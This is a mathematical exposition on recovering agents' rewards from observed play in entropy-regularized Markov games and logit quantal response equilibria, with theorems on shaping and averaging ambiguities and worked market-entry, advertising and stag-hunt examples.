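# Identifying agents' rewards from entropy-regularized Markov games and quantal response equilibria

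## Markov games, noisy best responses and the single-agent result

Reward identification is the study of how much an observer can learn about an agent's goals from its behavior. Computer scientists call the practical side inverse reinforcement learning, because it infers a reward from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behavior given a reward. Economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice, with people and firms as the agents and utility or profit as the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that the two fields independently arrived at similar equations. The problem gets harder when several agents act at once, because each responds to the others as well as to its own reward.

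Two firms, A and B, share a small market, and each chooses every month whether to be in it. Entering costs money, some of which a firm may recover by selling its equipment when it leaves, and each firm earns less when its rival is also in the market. An observer with decades of monthly records knows how often A stays when B is in and how often B enters after A has left. But the observer doesn't have the firms' accounts, and wants to know how much A earns in a month, what it paid to enter, and whether it would stay if B cut its prices. The same questions would arise if the firms were two pieces of software that set prices, with records of prices instead of entries.

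Economists have estimated many models of this kind. In *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) single out the sunk cost of entry (the entry cost minus what the firm recovers when it leaves) as a key quantity in studies of entry and exit, because it affects how many firms a market ends up with.

An observer can forecast next month's choices from the frequencies of past choices, but needs to know the rewards to predict how agents will respond when conditions change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that it is hard to predict the effect of a cut from past data alone. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same consumers would behave under other taxes. This works only if the estimated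 preferences are correct, because incorrect ones can also reproduce behavior under the existing tax.

### The game and the policies

A Markov game has a set of states, a transition kernel and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. If agent i plays a_i in state s while the others play a_-i, agent i receives R_i(s, a_i, a_-i), and the next state is s' with probability P(s' | s, a_i, a_-i). In the two-firm market, the state records which firms were in last month, so there are four states, and each firm has two actions. With a discount factor γ in [0, 1), a reward t periods away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now.

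A policy π_i(a | s) gives the probability that agent i plays action a in state s, so it depends only on the current state. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that this excludes the strategies economists typically use to describe tacit collusion, where a firm's price today depends on who undercut whom last year. An analyst who suspects two pricing programs of tacit collusion has to include the relevant history in the state.

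Now suppose B's policy stays fixed. B is then part of A's environment, and A faces a single-agent problem, a Markov decision process. Its reward r(s, a) is the average of R_A(s, a, b) over B's actions b, weighted by π_B(b | s), and its transition kernel P(s' | s, a) is averaged in the same way. The theory for games builds on the theory of this simpler problem.

### Choosing noisily

A perfectly optimal agent's behavior reveals little about its reward. In a Markov decision process, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the same action in a given state, so its behavior shows that this action is optimal but not how much better it is than the others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even trivial rewards can fit such behavior. A constant reward fits, because it makes every action optimal. A reward that gives a fixed positive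 amount for the agent's chosen action and zero for any other also fits.

Entropy regularization gives the agent a reason to keep some randomness. The entropy of a policy in state s is H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is zero when the agent always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. The agent now maximizes

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) + λ H(π(· | s_t)) ) ],

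where the temperature λ > 0 sets how much the randomness is worth. Let V(s) be the highest value of this sum from state s, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s') | s, a] be the value of playing a now and continuing optimally. In each state the agent picks probabilities q to maximize Σ_a q(a) Q(s, a) + λ H(q). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so Q(s, a) − λ log q(a) must be the same number for every action. The probabilities are therefore proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Putting in the normalizing sum gives

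V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/λ )

π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ ).

The equation for V is the soft Bellman equation (V also appears on the right-hand side, inside Q). The formula for π is called logit choice in economics and softmax in computer science. Every action has a positive probability, and the log-odds between two actions equal their difference in value divided by λ. For example, an agent that plays one action nine times as often as another values it about 2.2λ more. The noise therefore lets an observer infer how much worse the agent considers an action from how often the agent passes it up. As λ falls toward zero, the agent approaches a perfect optimizer, and as λ grows, its choices approach uniformly random.

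A logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is optimal in this soft sense given all the others. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the idea for games that people play once. Players choose better strategies more often and assume that everyone else does too, and the equilibrium is a fixed point of this process. Their paper, *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proves that an equilibrium always exists. It also shows that as the noise in the logit version goes to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

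The same pair extended QRE to games with several moves in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), with a separate noisy choice at each decision point. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) that the result generally differs from an equilibrium in which each player makes one noisy choice among complete plans. Players in a Markov game choose state by state, so the 1998 version is the relevant one. In two-player zero-sum Markov games the QRE is unique, while other games can have several. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) applies QRE to these zero-sum games with the aim of recovering rewards from sales records.

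In the centipede game, two players take turns either grabbing the larger share of a growing pot or passing, and people in experiments pass far more often than the standard theory predicts. Earlier work attributed this to altruism, which is a claim about rewards. In their 1998 paper, McKelvey and Palfrey found that logit noise could explain the passing instead. An analyst who models the noise incorrectly may therefore infer goals that people do not have.

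### A cost of precision, or a hidden payoff

The logit formula has two quite different interpretations. In the first, which takes the entropy model literally, the agent randomizes because its objective penalizes precision. With k actions, λ H(q) equals λ log k minus λ times the relative entropy between q and the uniform distribution. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the agent incurs a penalty of λ for each unit by which q departs from uniform.

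Econometricians derive the same logit probabilities from private payoff shocks. Suppose A's total payoff from action a this month is Q(s, a) + ε(a), where A sees the shock ε(a) before choosing and outsiders never see it. A shock might be a key employee's illness or a supplier's one-off discount. A then takes the best action without randomizing, and the choices look random only to outsiders. Let the shocks be independent across actions and months, with mean zero and a Gumbel distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution) of scale λ. Leaving aside the constant that centers the shocks at zero, the chance that every Q(s, a) + ε(a) falls below x is a product of terms of the form exp(−exp(−(x − Q(s, a))/λ)). The product equals a single term of the same form, with λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ) in place of Q(s, a). That expression is V(s) in the soft Bellman equation, and it is the average payoff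 of the best action. A similar calculation shows that A takes action a with exactly the logit probability.

In the months when A chooses a, the average shock on a is −λ log π(a | s), because a firm takes an unattractive action only when the shock on it is unusually high. Averaging over the actions gives λ H(π(· | s)), so the entropy bonus in the regularized model equals the mean hidden payoff in the model with shocks. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the two models have the same reward, discount factor and kernel, they also have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution over records of states and actions. The models therefore can't be distinguished using such a record, however long it is.

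Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a more palatable model by Matejka and McKay, which also leads to logit choice but uses entropy to measure the effort of finding out how good the options are. That model covers only a single decision. With repeated decisions the agent would learn over time, and its beliefs would have to become part of the state. The doubt is weaker for software, because engineers can choose the objective. In soft Q-learning, a training method that Rawat and Rust describe, they include the entropy term so that the program keeps trying every action.

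Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that when firms decide whether to be in a market and know everything about each other, an equilibrium without deliberate randomizing may not exist. Adding private shocks to the game solves this problem. Like the observer, A's rival B then cannot see A's shocks and has to work with A's choice probabilities.

The logit shape is an assumption under both interpretations, and it is an important one. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE with a less specific noise distribution can fit any behavior in a one-shot game.

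### What one agent's behavior determines

In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) call two sets of parameters observationally equivalent if they predict the same choice probabilities in every state, and call a model identified if no two different sets are equivalent. Identification concerns what an observer could work out from unlimited data. Cao and colleagues explain that having unlimited data amounts to knowing π and P exactly, because if the agent keeps returning to every state, the observed frequencies of actions and transitions converge to the true probabilities.

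With a finite sample, the observer can only estimate the difference in value between two actions. If an agent visits a state 1,000 times and takes one of two actions on 10 of those visits, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.32, so the standard error of the estimated difference in value is about 0.32λ. More data reduce this error but not the ambiguity in the following theorem.

**Theorem.** Fix the kernel P, the discount factor γ, the temperature λ and a policy π that gives every action a positive probability. A reward r makes π the soft-optimal policy if and only if, for some function V of the state,

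r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s, a].

Every function V gives such a reward, and V is then the agent's value function.

**Proof.** Suppose π is soft-optimal for r. Taking logs in the logit formula gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting r(s, a) + γ E[V(s') | s, a] for Q(s, a) and rearranging gives the equation.

For the converse, pick any V at all and define r by the equation. Then r(s, a) + γ E[V(s') | s, a] = λ log π(a | s) + V(s). Put this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. It becomes λ log Σ_a π(a | s) exp(V(s)/λ), which is just V(s), because the probabilities sum to one. So V solves the soft Bellman equation. The equation has only one solution, since its right-hand side is a contraction: applied to two candidate value functions, it shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ. Hence V is the value function, and the logit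 formula returns π. ∎

Subtracting one fitting reward from another cancels the λ log π terms and leaves φ(s) − γ E[φ(s') | s, a], where φ is the difference between the two value functions. Adding a term of this form to a reward is called potential shaping, after work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. It doesn't change the agent's choices because the agent gains φ(s) now and loses the discounted expected value of φ(s'), then gains φ(s') at the next step, and so on. Everything cancels except φ at the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. By the theorem, this is the only ambiguity for a logit agent in a fixed environment. A perfect optimizer's choices leave more ambiguity because, for example, doubling all its rewards would not change them.

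Cao and colleagues also count the degrees of freedom. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one V(s) for each state.

The entry problem shows how much room this leaves. Take firm A alone in a market, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Its state is whether it was in last month, and its choice this month becomes its state next month. Suppose A stays in 90% of the time when it is an incumbent and enters 20% of the time when it is an outsider. Three of the rewards that fit this behavior exactly are:

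| Situation | Observed probability | Reward if V = 0 | Reward if leaving pays 0 | Reward if leaving pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent stays | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Incumbent leaves | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 | 2 |
| Outsider enters | 0.2 | −1.61 | −3.26 | −5.06 |
| Outsider stays out | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |

In the V = 0 column, firm A's future is worth the same whatever it does, so it can act as if only this month counted. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such an agent. In the other two columns, A looks ahead. Entry costs A 3.58 (the difference between what an incumbent and an entrant earn this month) if it gets nothing for its equipment, and 5.58 if it gets 2. The immediate gain from staying rather than leaving is 2.20, 0.33 or −1.47, depending on the column, so even its sign is undetermined.

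The sunk cost, which is the entry cost minus the payment on leaving, is 3.58 in every column and under every other reward that fits. Economists want this quantity most from entry data. In this small example, next month's state depends only on this month's choice, so the V terms drop out of the double difference and leave log(0.9/0.2) − log(0.1/0.8) = log 36. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the general point that identifying the reward itself requires a further assumption, but identifying a quantity that takes the same value under all the fitting rewards does not.

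Two economists, Magnac and Thesmar, had an earlier version of the theorem, for two periods and any known distribution of shocks, not only the Gumbel. They showed that once the discount factor, the shock distribution, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action are fixed, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the data. Fixing them differently gives another set that fits equally well. The reference action's present payoff is one free number per state, the same freedom as V(s) in the theorem. Magnac and Thesmar also stressed that choice frequencies reveal the differences in payoff between actions in a one-shot choice but not in a dynamic problem, as the shifting sign in the example shows.

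Cao and colleagues proved the infinite-horizon version for entropy-regularized agents, and the theorem uses their formula. Two papers from 2026 restate the result. Kang credits it to both groups. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it to continuous states and actions over a finite horizon, adding that rewards may also differ in situations that never occur.

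### A second environment

The rewards in the three columns imply the same past behavior for A, but different behavior once its circumstances change. Suppose the market may now close for good in any month, so that A's effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5. An incumbent still stays 90% of the time under the first reward, but about 71% under the second and about 45% under the third. An observer who sees A in both periods can rule out at least two of the three rewards.

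Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the same reward, at a known temperature, governs behavior in two environments with different transition kernels or discount factors, the single-agent formula holds in both. Setting the two expressions for r(s, a) equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the values of each state in each environment. If the environments differ enough for these equations to satisfy a rank condition, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The constant cannot be identified because adding the same number to every reward raises all values equally and changes no choice.

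In the two-firm market, a change in B's policy can give A a second environment, as a new tax or a shorter horizon can, because it changes A's averaged kernel. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses this in a setting with a leader and a follower, where the leader's policies create the different environments in which the follower responds. But Cao and colleagues assume the same reward in both environments, and if A's profits depend on what B does, a change in B's policy also changes A's averaged reward.

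## The set of rewards consistent with one agent's equilibrium play

While firm B's policy stays fixed, firm A's behavior depends only on the average of its reward over B's actions. Suppose that in some state B is in the market 80% of the time, and that A earns 2 from being in, whatever B does. A would behave the same way if it earned 1 with B in the market and 6 with B out, because the average is still 2. A's behavior therefore doesn't show whether competition lowers its reward. The observer also faces potential shaping, the ambiguity that remains for a single agent. In a logit equilibrium with a known temperature there are no other ambiguities, so the observer can write down every reward that fits A's behavior.

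### Reducing the game to one agent's problem

With the other agents' policies fixed, agent i faces the single-agent problem introduced earlier. Write a for agent i's action, b for the joint action of all the others, and π_-i(b | s) for the probability of b in state s. The averaged reward and the averaged kernel are

r(s, a) = Σ_b π_-i(b | s) R_i(s, a, b)

P̄(s' | s, a) = Σ_b π_-i(b | s) P(s' | s, a, b).

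The agents choose their actions independently given the state, and the other agents' choices depend only on the current state. Any policy of agent i therefore has the same expected discounted sum of rewards and entropy in the game as in the single-agent problem. So a policy is a soft best response to the other agents exactly when it is soft-optimal in the single-agent problem.

This step fails if the choices are not independent. For example, if both firms hear a rumor about demand that the observer never hears, B will tend to be in the market when A is, so the right weights on b will depend on a.

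Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a reduction of this kind to split reward inference for N agents into N single-agent problems. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the reduction with the single-agent theorem of Cao and colleagues. Applied to r and P̄, that theorem implies that a reward R_i makes π_i a soft best response if and only if, for some function V of the state,

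Σ_b π_-i(b | s) R_i(s, a, b) = λ log π_i(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄(s' | s, a) V(s').

This averaged equation restricts only the average of R_i over b. The remaining step is to go back from averages to the reward itself.

### Undoing the averaging

**Theorem.** Fix the kernel, the discount factor, agent i's temperature and everyone's policies, with every action of agent i having positive probability. Suppose the reward R_i fits, meaning that it makes π_i a soft best response to π_-i. Then another reward R_i' also fits if and only if

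R_i'(s, a, b) = R_i(s, a, b) + φ(s) − γ E[φ(s') | s, a, b] + δ(s, a, b)

for some function φ of the state and some function δ with Σ_b π_-i(b | s) δ(s, a, b) = 0 for every s and a. Only one pair φ, δ gives any particular R_i'.

**Proof.** Suppose both rewards fit, with value functions V and V', and let φ = V' − V. Subtracting one averaged equation from the other cancels the λ log π_i terms, so the average of R_i' − R_i over b is φ(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄(s' | s, a) φ(s'). The shaping term φ(s) − γ E[φ(s') | s, a, b] has the same average, because P̄ is the average of P over b. The difference between R_i' − R_i and the shaping term, denoted δ, therefore averages to zero over b.

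Conversely, if a reward R_i fits, it still fits after we add a shaping term and a δ that averages to zero. These additions change the averaged reward by φ(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄(s' | s, a) φ(s'), which is potential shaping in agent i's single-agent problem, so π_i is still soft-optimal.

It remains to show that the two parts share only zero. Suppose some shaping term also averages to zero over b. Then φ(s) = γ Σ_s' P̄(s' | s, a) φ(s') for every s and a. In the state where |φ| is largest, the right-hand side is at most γ times that largest value. Since γ < 1, φ must be zero everywhere, and so must the shaping term. If two different pairs gave the same R_i', subtracting one from the other would produce a nonzero term of both kinds, which is impossible. ∎

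The term δ is the averaging ambiguity. In the opening example, where the rewards change from 2 and 2 to 1 and 6, δ is −1 when B is in the market and +4 when B is out.

An observer of a single equilibrium can never rule out that an agent's reward ignores the other agents' actions. If a reward fits, then so does its average over the other agents' equilibrium actions, r(s, a), because the difference between the two averages to zero. The reward λ log π_i(a | s) also fits and is even simpler. It amounts to assuming that the agent likes whatever it often does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* treats this log-policy reward as a particularly simple representative of the fitting set for a single agent, and it fits in a game too. Similarly, Liu and Lin (2026) explain in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that in market entry,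 a payoff that is high with the rival in and low with the rival out can look the same as one that doesn't depend on the rival.

The only reward in agent i's condition is its own. A list of rewards, one per agent, therefore fits the observed equilibrium exactly when each reward satisfies the condition for its agent. Learning B's reward would not narrow the set for A unless the analyst assumed some link between the two. The proof also doesn't depend on why the other agents act as they do. The theorem would still hold for A if B were following a fixed rule or making mistakes, as long as B's policy depended only on the state.

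The result also extends beyond logit noise. Liu and Lin allow any known distribution of private shocks for which choice probabilities determine the differences in value between actions. A different distribution changes the log terms in the averaged equation, but subtracting one fitting reward from another cancels these terms, so shaping and averaging are still the only ambiguities.

### Counting what is left free

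Let M be the number of states, A the number of agent i's actions, and B the number of its opponents' joint actions. The reward R_i then consists of MAB unknown numbers.

To see how many equations behavior supplies, pick one of agent i's actions as a reference and call it 0. Write r_a and π_a for the lists, over states, of the averaged reward of action a and its probability, and P̄_a for the matrix of averaged transition probabilities under a. For the reference action, the averaged equation gives V = (I − γP̄_0)⁻¹ (r_0 − λ log π_0). Substituting this into the equation for any other action eliminates V:

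λ log(π_a / π_0) = r_a − r_0 + γ (P̄_a − P̄_0)(I − γP̄_0)⁻¹ (r_0 − λ log π_0).

Everything here is known except r_a and r_0, which are linear in the unknown rewards. There is one equation for each state and each action other than the reference, or M(A − 1) in total. Liu and Lin base their analysis on the same system, which in their version also covers other noise distributions.

The theorem gives the number of free directions without counting equations. The function φ has M values, and different choices of φ produce different shaping terms, so φ contributes M free numbers. For each state and own action, δ has B numbers with one restriction, so it contributes B − 1 free numbers, or MA(B − 1) in all. Because only zero is both a shaping term and an allowed δ, the total is M + MA(B − 1). This equals MAB − M(A − 1), the number of unknowns minus the number of equations, so the equations are all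 independent.

| Setting | Unknown rewards | Equations | Shaping directions | Averaging directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone, two states | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two states, two actions each | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two-firm entry market | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Five-firm entry market | 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 960 |

In the five-firm market, each firm is in or out and the state records which firms were in last month, so there are 32 states, and the four rivals have 16 joint actions. Almost all the unknowns concern how one firm's profit depends on its rivals' actions, and no amount of data from a single equilibrium can identify them. The number of shaping directions depends only on the number of states. One of these directions adds the same constant to every reward.

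With a single state, the shaping term is a constant. This agrees with *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, where behavior against a fixed opponent policy in a one-state game determines the averaged reward up to a constant.

### A market with low and high demand

The case with 8 unknowns is small enough to check by hand. A firm and its rival each decide every month whether to advertise, and demand is either low (L) or high (H). Let a = 1 if the firm advertises and b = 1 if the rival does. In either state, the chance of high demand next month is 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.3b. The discount factor is 0.9, and the rival advertises half the time.

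If φ(L) = 0 and φ(H) = 10, the shaping term at L is −0.9 × 10 × (0.2 + 0.3a + 0.3b), which runs from −1.8 if neither firm advertises to −7.2 if both do. At H it is 10 higher. Suppose the firm's true reward at L is −1 if it advertises and 0 if it doesn't, whatever its rival does. The table lists this reward and two other rewards at L that fit the same behavior, provided the rewards at H change correspondingly.

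| Firm | Rival | True reward | After shaping | After shaping and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't advertise | Doesn't advertise | 0 | −1.8 | −3.15 |
| Doesn't advertise | Advertises | 0 | −4.5 | −3.15 |
| Advertises | Doesn't advertise | −1 | −5.5 | −6.85 |
| Advertises | Advertises | −1 | −8.2 | −6.85 |

In the shaped reward, the rival's advertising lowers the firm's immediate reward by 2.7, although the true reward does not depend on the rival. The firm's behavior stays the same because high demand is now worth 10 more to it. The rival's advertising raises the chance of high demand by 0.3, so the discounted gain is 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7, which offsets the immediate loss. In the last column, an averaging term removes the reward's apparent dependence on the rival. That column fits only because the rival advertises half the time, whereas the shaped reward would fit for any policy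 of the rival.

The firm's behavior provides two equations, one for s = L and one for s = H:

λ log( π(1 | s) / π(0 | s) ) = r(s, 1) − r(s, 0) + 0.27 (V(H) − V(L)).

The factor 0.27 is the discount factor times 0.3, the amount by which the firm's own advertising raises the chance of high demand. The next state doesn't depend on the current one here, so V(H) − V(L) is r(H, 0) − r(L, 0) − λ log( π(0 | H) / π(0 | L) ). Shaping lowers r(s, 1) − r(s, 0) by 2.7 in both states and raises V(H) − V(L) by 10, so both equations still hold. The six free directions are φ(L), φ(H) and one number for each of the four combinations of state and own action. The analyst can add that number to the reward when the rival advertises and subtract it when the rival doesn't.

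In the two-firm entry market, shaping can move the entire loss from competition to the following month. Let φ be −10 if both firms were in the market last month and 0 otherwise. Shaping then adds 9 to A's reward in a month when both firms are in and subtracts 10 in the month after. So a firm that loses 9 in every month of competition behaves exactly like one that instead loses 10 a month later.

### Sunk costs with a rival in the market

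When firm A was alone in its market, every reward that fit its play implied the same sunk cost of entry. With a rival, firm B, rewards that fit A's play can imply different sunk costs. Suppose B was out last month and enters 30% of the time if A was in last month and 60% if A was out. Now change A's reward for being in the market this month as follows.

| A last month | B this month | Probability | Change in A's reward for being in |
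|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | 0.3 | −7 |
| In | Out | 0.7 | +3 |
| Out | In | 0.6 | −4 |
| Out | Out | 0.4 | +6 |

The average change is zero whether A was in or out, so A's behavior doesn't change. But competition now lowers A's reward by 10 more than before. The sunk cost is also 3 lower whatever B does, because an incumbent's reward for being in has fallen by 3 relative to an entrant's.

A may stay in the market because entering again would be expensive, or because B tends to stay out when A is already there. A's behavior doesn't determine how much each reason contributes. The more an analyst attributes to B's reluctance, the smaller the sunk cost of entry needed to explain why A stays.

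Shaping doesn't cause this problem in this market, because next month's state depends only on what the two firms do this month. For any given action of B, the shaping terms therefore cancel out of the sunk cost, as they did for A alone. If B's choices didn't depend on whether A was in the market last month, and the analyst assumed that the sunk cost doesn't vary with B's current action, every reward that fits would again imply the same sunk cost.

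### Another way to write the set

Freihaut and Ramponi describe the same set of rewards with a formula. They solve the averaged equation for the reward at one opponent action. With two players, the result is

R(s, a, b) = [ λ log π_1(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄(s' | s, a) V(s') − Σ_b'≠b π_2(b' | s) R(s, a, b') ] / π_2(b | s).

An analyst can choose any V and any rewards for all but one of the opponent's actions, then use the formula to compute the reward for the remaining action. This gives M + MA(B − 1) free choices, as in the theorem. The formula makes it easy to construct a fitting reward, and the theorem separates the differences between fitting rewards into shaping and averaging, which have different effects once the opponent's policy changes.

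Because of the division by π_2(b | s), behavior only loosely constrains rewards against actions the opponent rarely plays. If the opponent plays b 1% of the time, a 0.1 increase in the reward against all its other actions must be offset by a 9.9 decrease in the reward against b to keep the agent's behavior the same.

To show that the rewards are underdetermined, Freihaut and Ramponi note that a reward has one entry for each state and pair of actions, whereas the equilibrium gives only one condition for each state and single action, or MA conditions for one player and MB for the other. These counts are correct for the averaged equations, but each player's equations also contain M unknown values of V. Equivalently, each player's probabilities sum to one in every state. This leaves M(A − 1) independent restrictions on rewards for one player and M(B − 1) for the other. In the two-firm market,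 there are therefore 8 restrictions, not 16, on 32 unknown rewards.

### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare. Freihaut and Ramponi use the game to show how little an observer learns about rewards from a Nash equilibrium without noise. If both hunters always hunt stag, the observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. They give two examples of rewards that satisfy this condition but change which other equilibria exist. In the first, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare disappears. The second adds equilibria in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

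They also prove that such mistakes can cause large losses. In their Markov version, matching choices lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later period, and mismatched choices lead to a state that gives none. An analyst who sees only one equilibrium may recover a reward under which mismatching is also an equilibrium. Agents trained on that reward may then settle on mismatching, with a loss of order 1/(1 − γ).

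Freihaut and Ramponi argue that noisy play helps to avoid these problems. Suppose each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise, and that their temperatures are 2 and 1. In the logit equilibrium, hunter 1 hunts stag 78.4% of the time and hunter 2 does so 89.4% of the time. Let x be how much better stag is than hare for a hunter whose partner hunts stag, and y how much better hare is than stag if the partner hunts hare. The true values are x = 3 and y = 1 for both hunters. The equation for hunter 1 is

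0.894x − 0.106y = 2 log(0.784/0.216) ≈ 2.58,

and the equation for hunter 2 is 0.784x − 0.216y ≈ 2.14.

If the analyst doesn't assume that the hunters have the same rewards, each equation has its own x and y. Hunter 1's behavior is then consistent with x = 2.58 and y = −2.58, so that hunter 1 prefers stag by the same amount whatever hunter 2 does. It is also consistent with x = −1 and y ≈ −33, and hunter 2's behavior is consistent with x = −1 and y ≈ −13.5. If both hunters have x = −1 and these values of y, each wants to do the opposite of the other, and the pure Nash equilibria are the two in which they choose differently. The observed frequencies are still a logit equilibrium under these rewards.

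So logit noise alone doesn't exclude rewards that turn the game into its opposite. Freihaut and Ramponi fitted rewards to logit play in a simple game 10,000 times, and no new pure equilibria arose. The recovered rewards also correlated more strongly with the true ones than rewards recovered from Nash play did. This is probably because their framework limits the size of rewards. If all rewards in the stag hunt lie between −3 and 3, then y lies between −6 and 6. Hunter 1's x must then be between about 2.2 and 3.6, and hunter 2's between about 1.1 and 4.4. Both are positive, so stag is always the best reply to stag and a mismatched pair can't be an equilibrium. But y can still have either sign, so the analyst doesn't know whether hare is the best reply to hare, and therefore whether the game is a stag hunt.

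Freihaut and Ramponi also state that entropy regularization makes the equilibrium unique. This is true at high enough temperatures but not in general. If both hunters have a temperature of 0.25, the same stag hunt has three logit equilibria, in which each hunter hunts stag about 3%, 13% or nearly 100% of the time. The theorem above holds without uniqueness, because it starts from the policies the agents actually play.

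If the analyst assumes that both hunters have the same rewards, x and y are the same in both equations, and the only solution is x = 3 and y = 1. The solution is unique because the hunters have different temperatures. With equal temperatures, they would hunt stag equally often in this game, and the second equation would repeat the first.

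## Which hidden reward differences change predicted behavior

All the rewards that fit an observed equilibrium describe it equally well, so the choice among them doesn't matter until something changes. Potential shaping doesn't affect predicted behavior as long as the transition kernel and discount factor stay the same, even if every agent changes policy. The averaging ambiguity can make predictions wrong as soon as opponents change their policies. It is more often a problem than potential shaping because most changes to a game lead the agents to adjust to one another.

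### Shaping preserves every equilibrium

**Theorem.** Fix the kernel and the discount factor. For each agent i, pick any function φ_i of the state and replace the reward R_i(s, a, b) with

R_i(s, a, b) + φ_i(s) − γ E[φ_i(s') | s, a, b].

Then every agent has the same soft best responses to every policy of the others as before, and the game has the same logit equilibria.

**Proof.** Let the agents follow any policies at all from a starting state s_0. As in the single-agent case, the new terms cancel from one period to the next, and only φ_i(s_0) remains. Agent i's expected total of reward and entropy therefore rises by φ_i(s_0), whatever policies the agents follow. Adding the same number to the value of every policy doesn't change which one is best, so all best responses stay the same, and so do the equilibria. ∎

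The proof holds at any temperature and also works for Nash equilibria. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) uses the same cancellation to show that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves this result through the Bellman equations and adds a partial converse. Any bonus that depends on the current and next state but isn't a shaping term changes the equilibria of at least one game, though not necessarily the game an analyst is studying.

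The theorem also applies outside the observed equilibrium. If firm B receives a subsidy, or a different firm takes its place, a shaped version of firm A's reward still predicts A's response correctly. The same is true if A's own reward changes by a known amount, such as a tax of 1 on each advertisement. Subtracting the tax from both the recovered reward and the true reward leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it is still a shaping term.

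However, shaping can affect which equilibrium agents reach while they are learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with pairs of programs that learned by trial and error. One program's first move led either to a safe state worth 9 or to a state where both programs had to choose an action, earning 10 if their actions matched and losing 10 if they didn't. The pairs learned to match 72% of the time without shaping, and always did when the potentials favored matching. When the potentials favored mismatching, they never learned to match and took the safe 9 instead. Because mismatching isn't an equilibrium, the pairs settled on it only when given a bonus that was not a shaping term. So an analyst who trains new agents on a recovered reward may end up with a different equilibrium than the true reward would have produced, even if the two rewards differ only by shaping.

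### When the kernel changes

The shaping term contains an expectation over next states, and the analyst's recovered reward has the old kernel's probabilities built into it. Suppose the kernel changes from P to P*. The recovered reward then equals a harmlessly shaped version of the true reward plus an error of

γ ( E_P*[φ(s') | s, a, b] − E_P[φ(s') | s, a, b] ).

The analyst will predict behavior as if the agent received this extra amount.

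In the advertising market from the previous section, the firm's own advertising raises the chance of high demand next month by 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose advertising costs the firm 1, high demand earns it 5, and its temperature is 1. Advertising then brings a discounted expected gain of 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 1.35. Net of the cost, the log-odds of advertising are 0.35, so the firm advertises 58.7% of the time. Shaping the reward with φ(L) = 0 and φ(H) = 10 raises the apparent immediate cost of advertising to 3.7 and the value of high demand to 15. The expected gain rises to 4.05, so the log-odds are still 0.35.

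Then customers install ad blockers, so the firm's advertising still costs money but no longer affects demand. Under the true reward, the log-odds of advertising fall to −1, and the firm advertises 26.9% of the time. An analyst using the shaped reward would predict log-odds of −3.7, or 2.4%. With φ(H) = −10 instead, the prediction would be 84.6%. The firm's past behavior fits every value of φ(H), so that behavior alone is compatible with any rate of advertising after the change.

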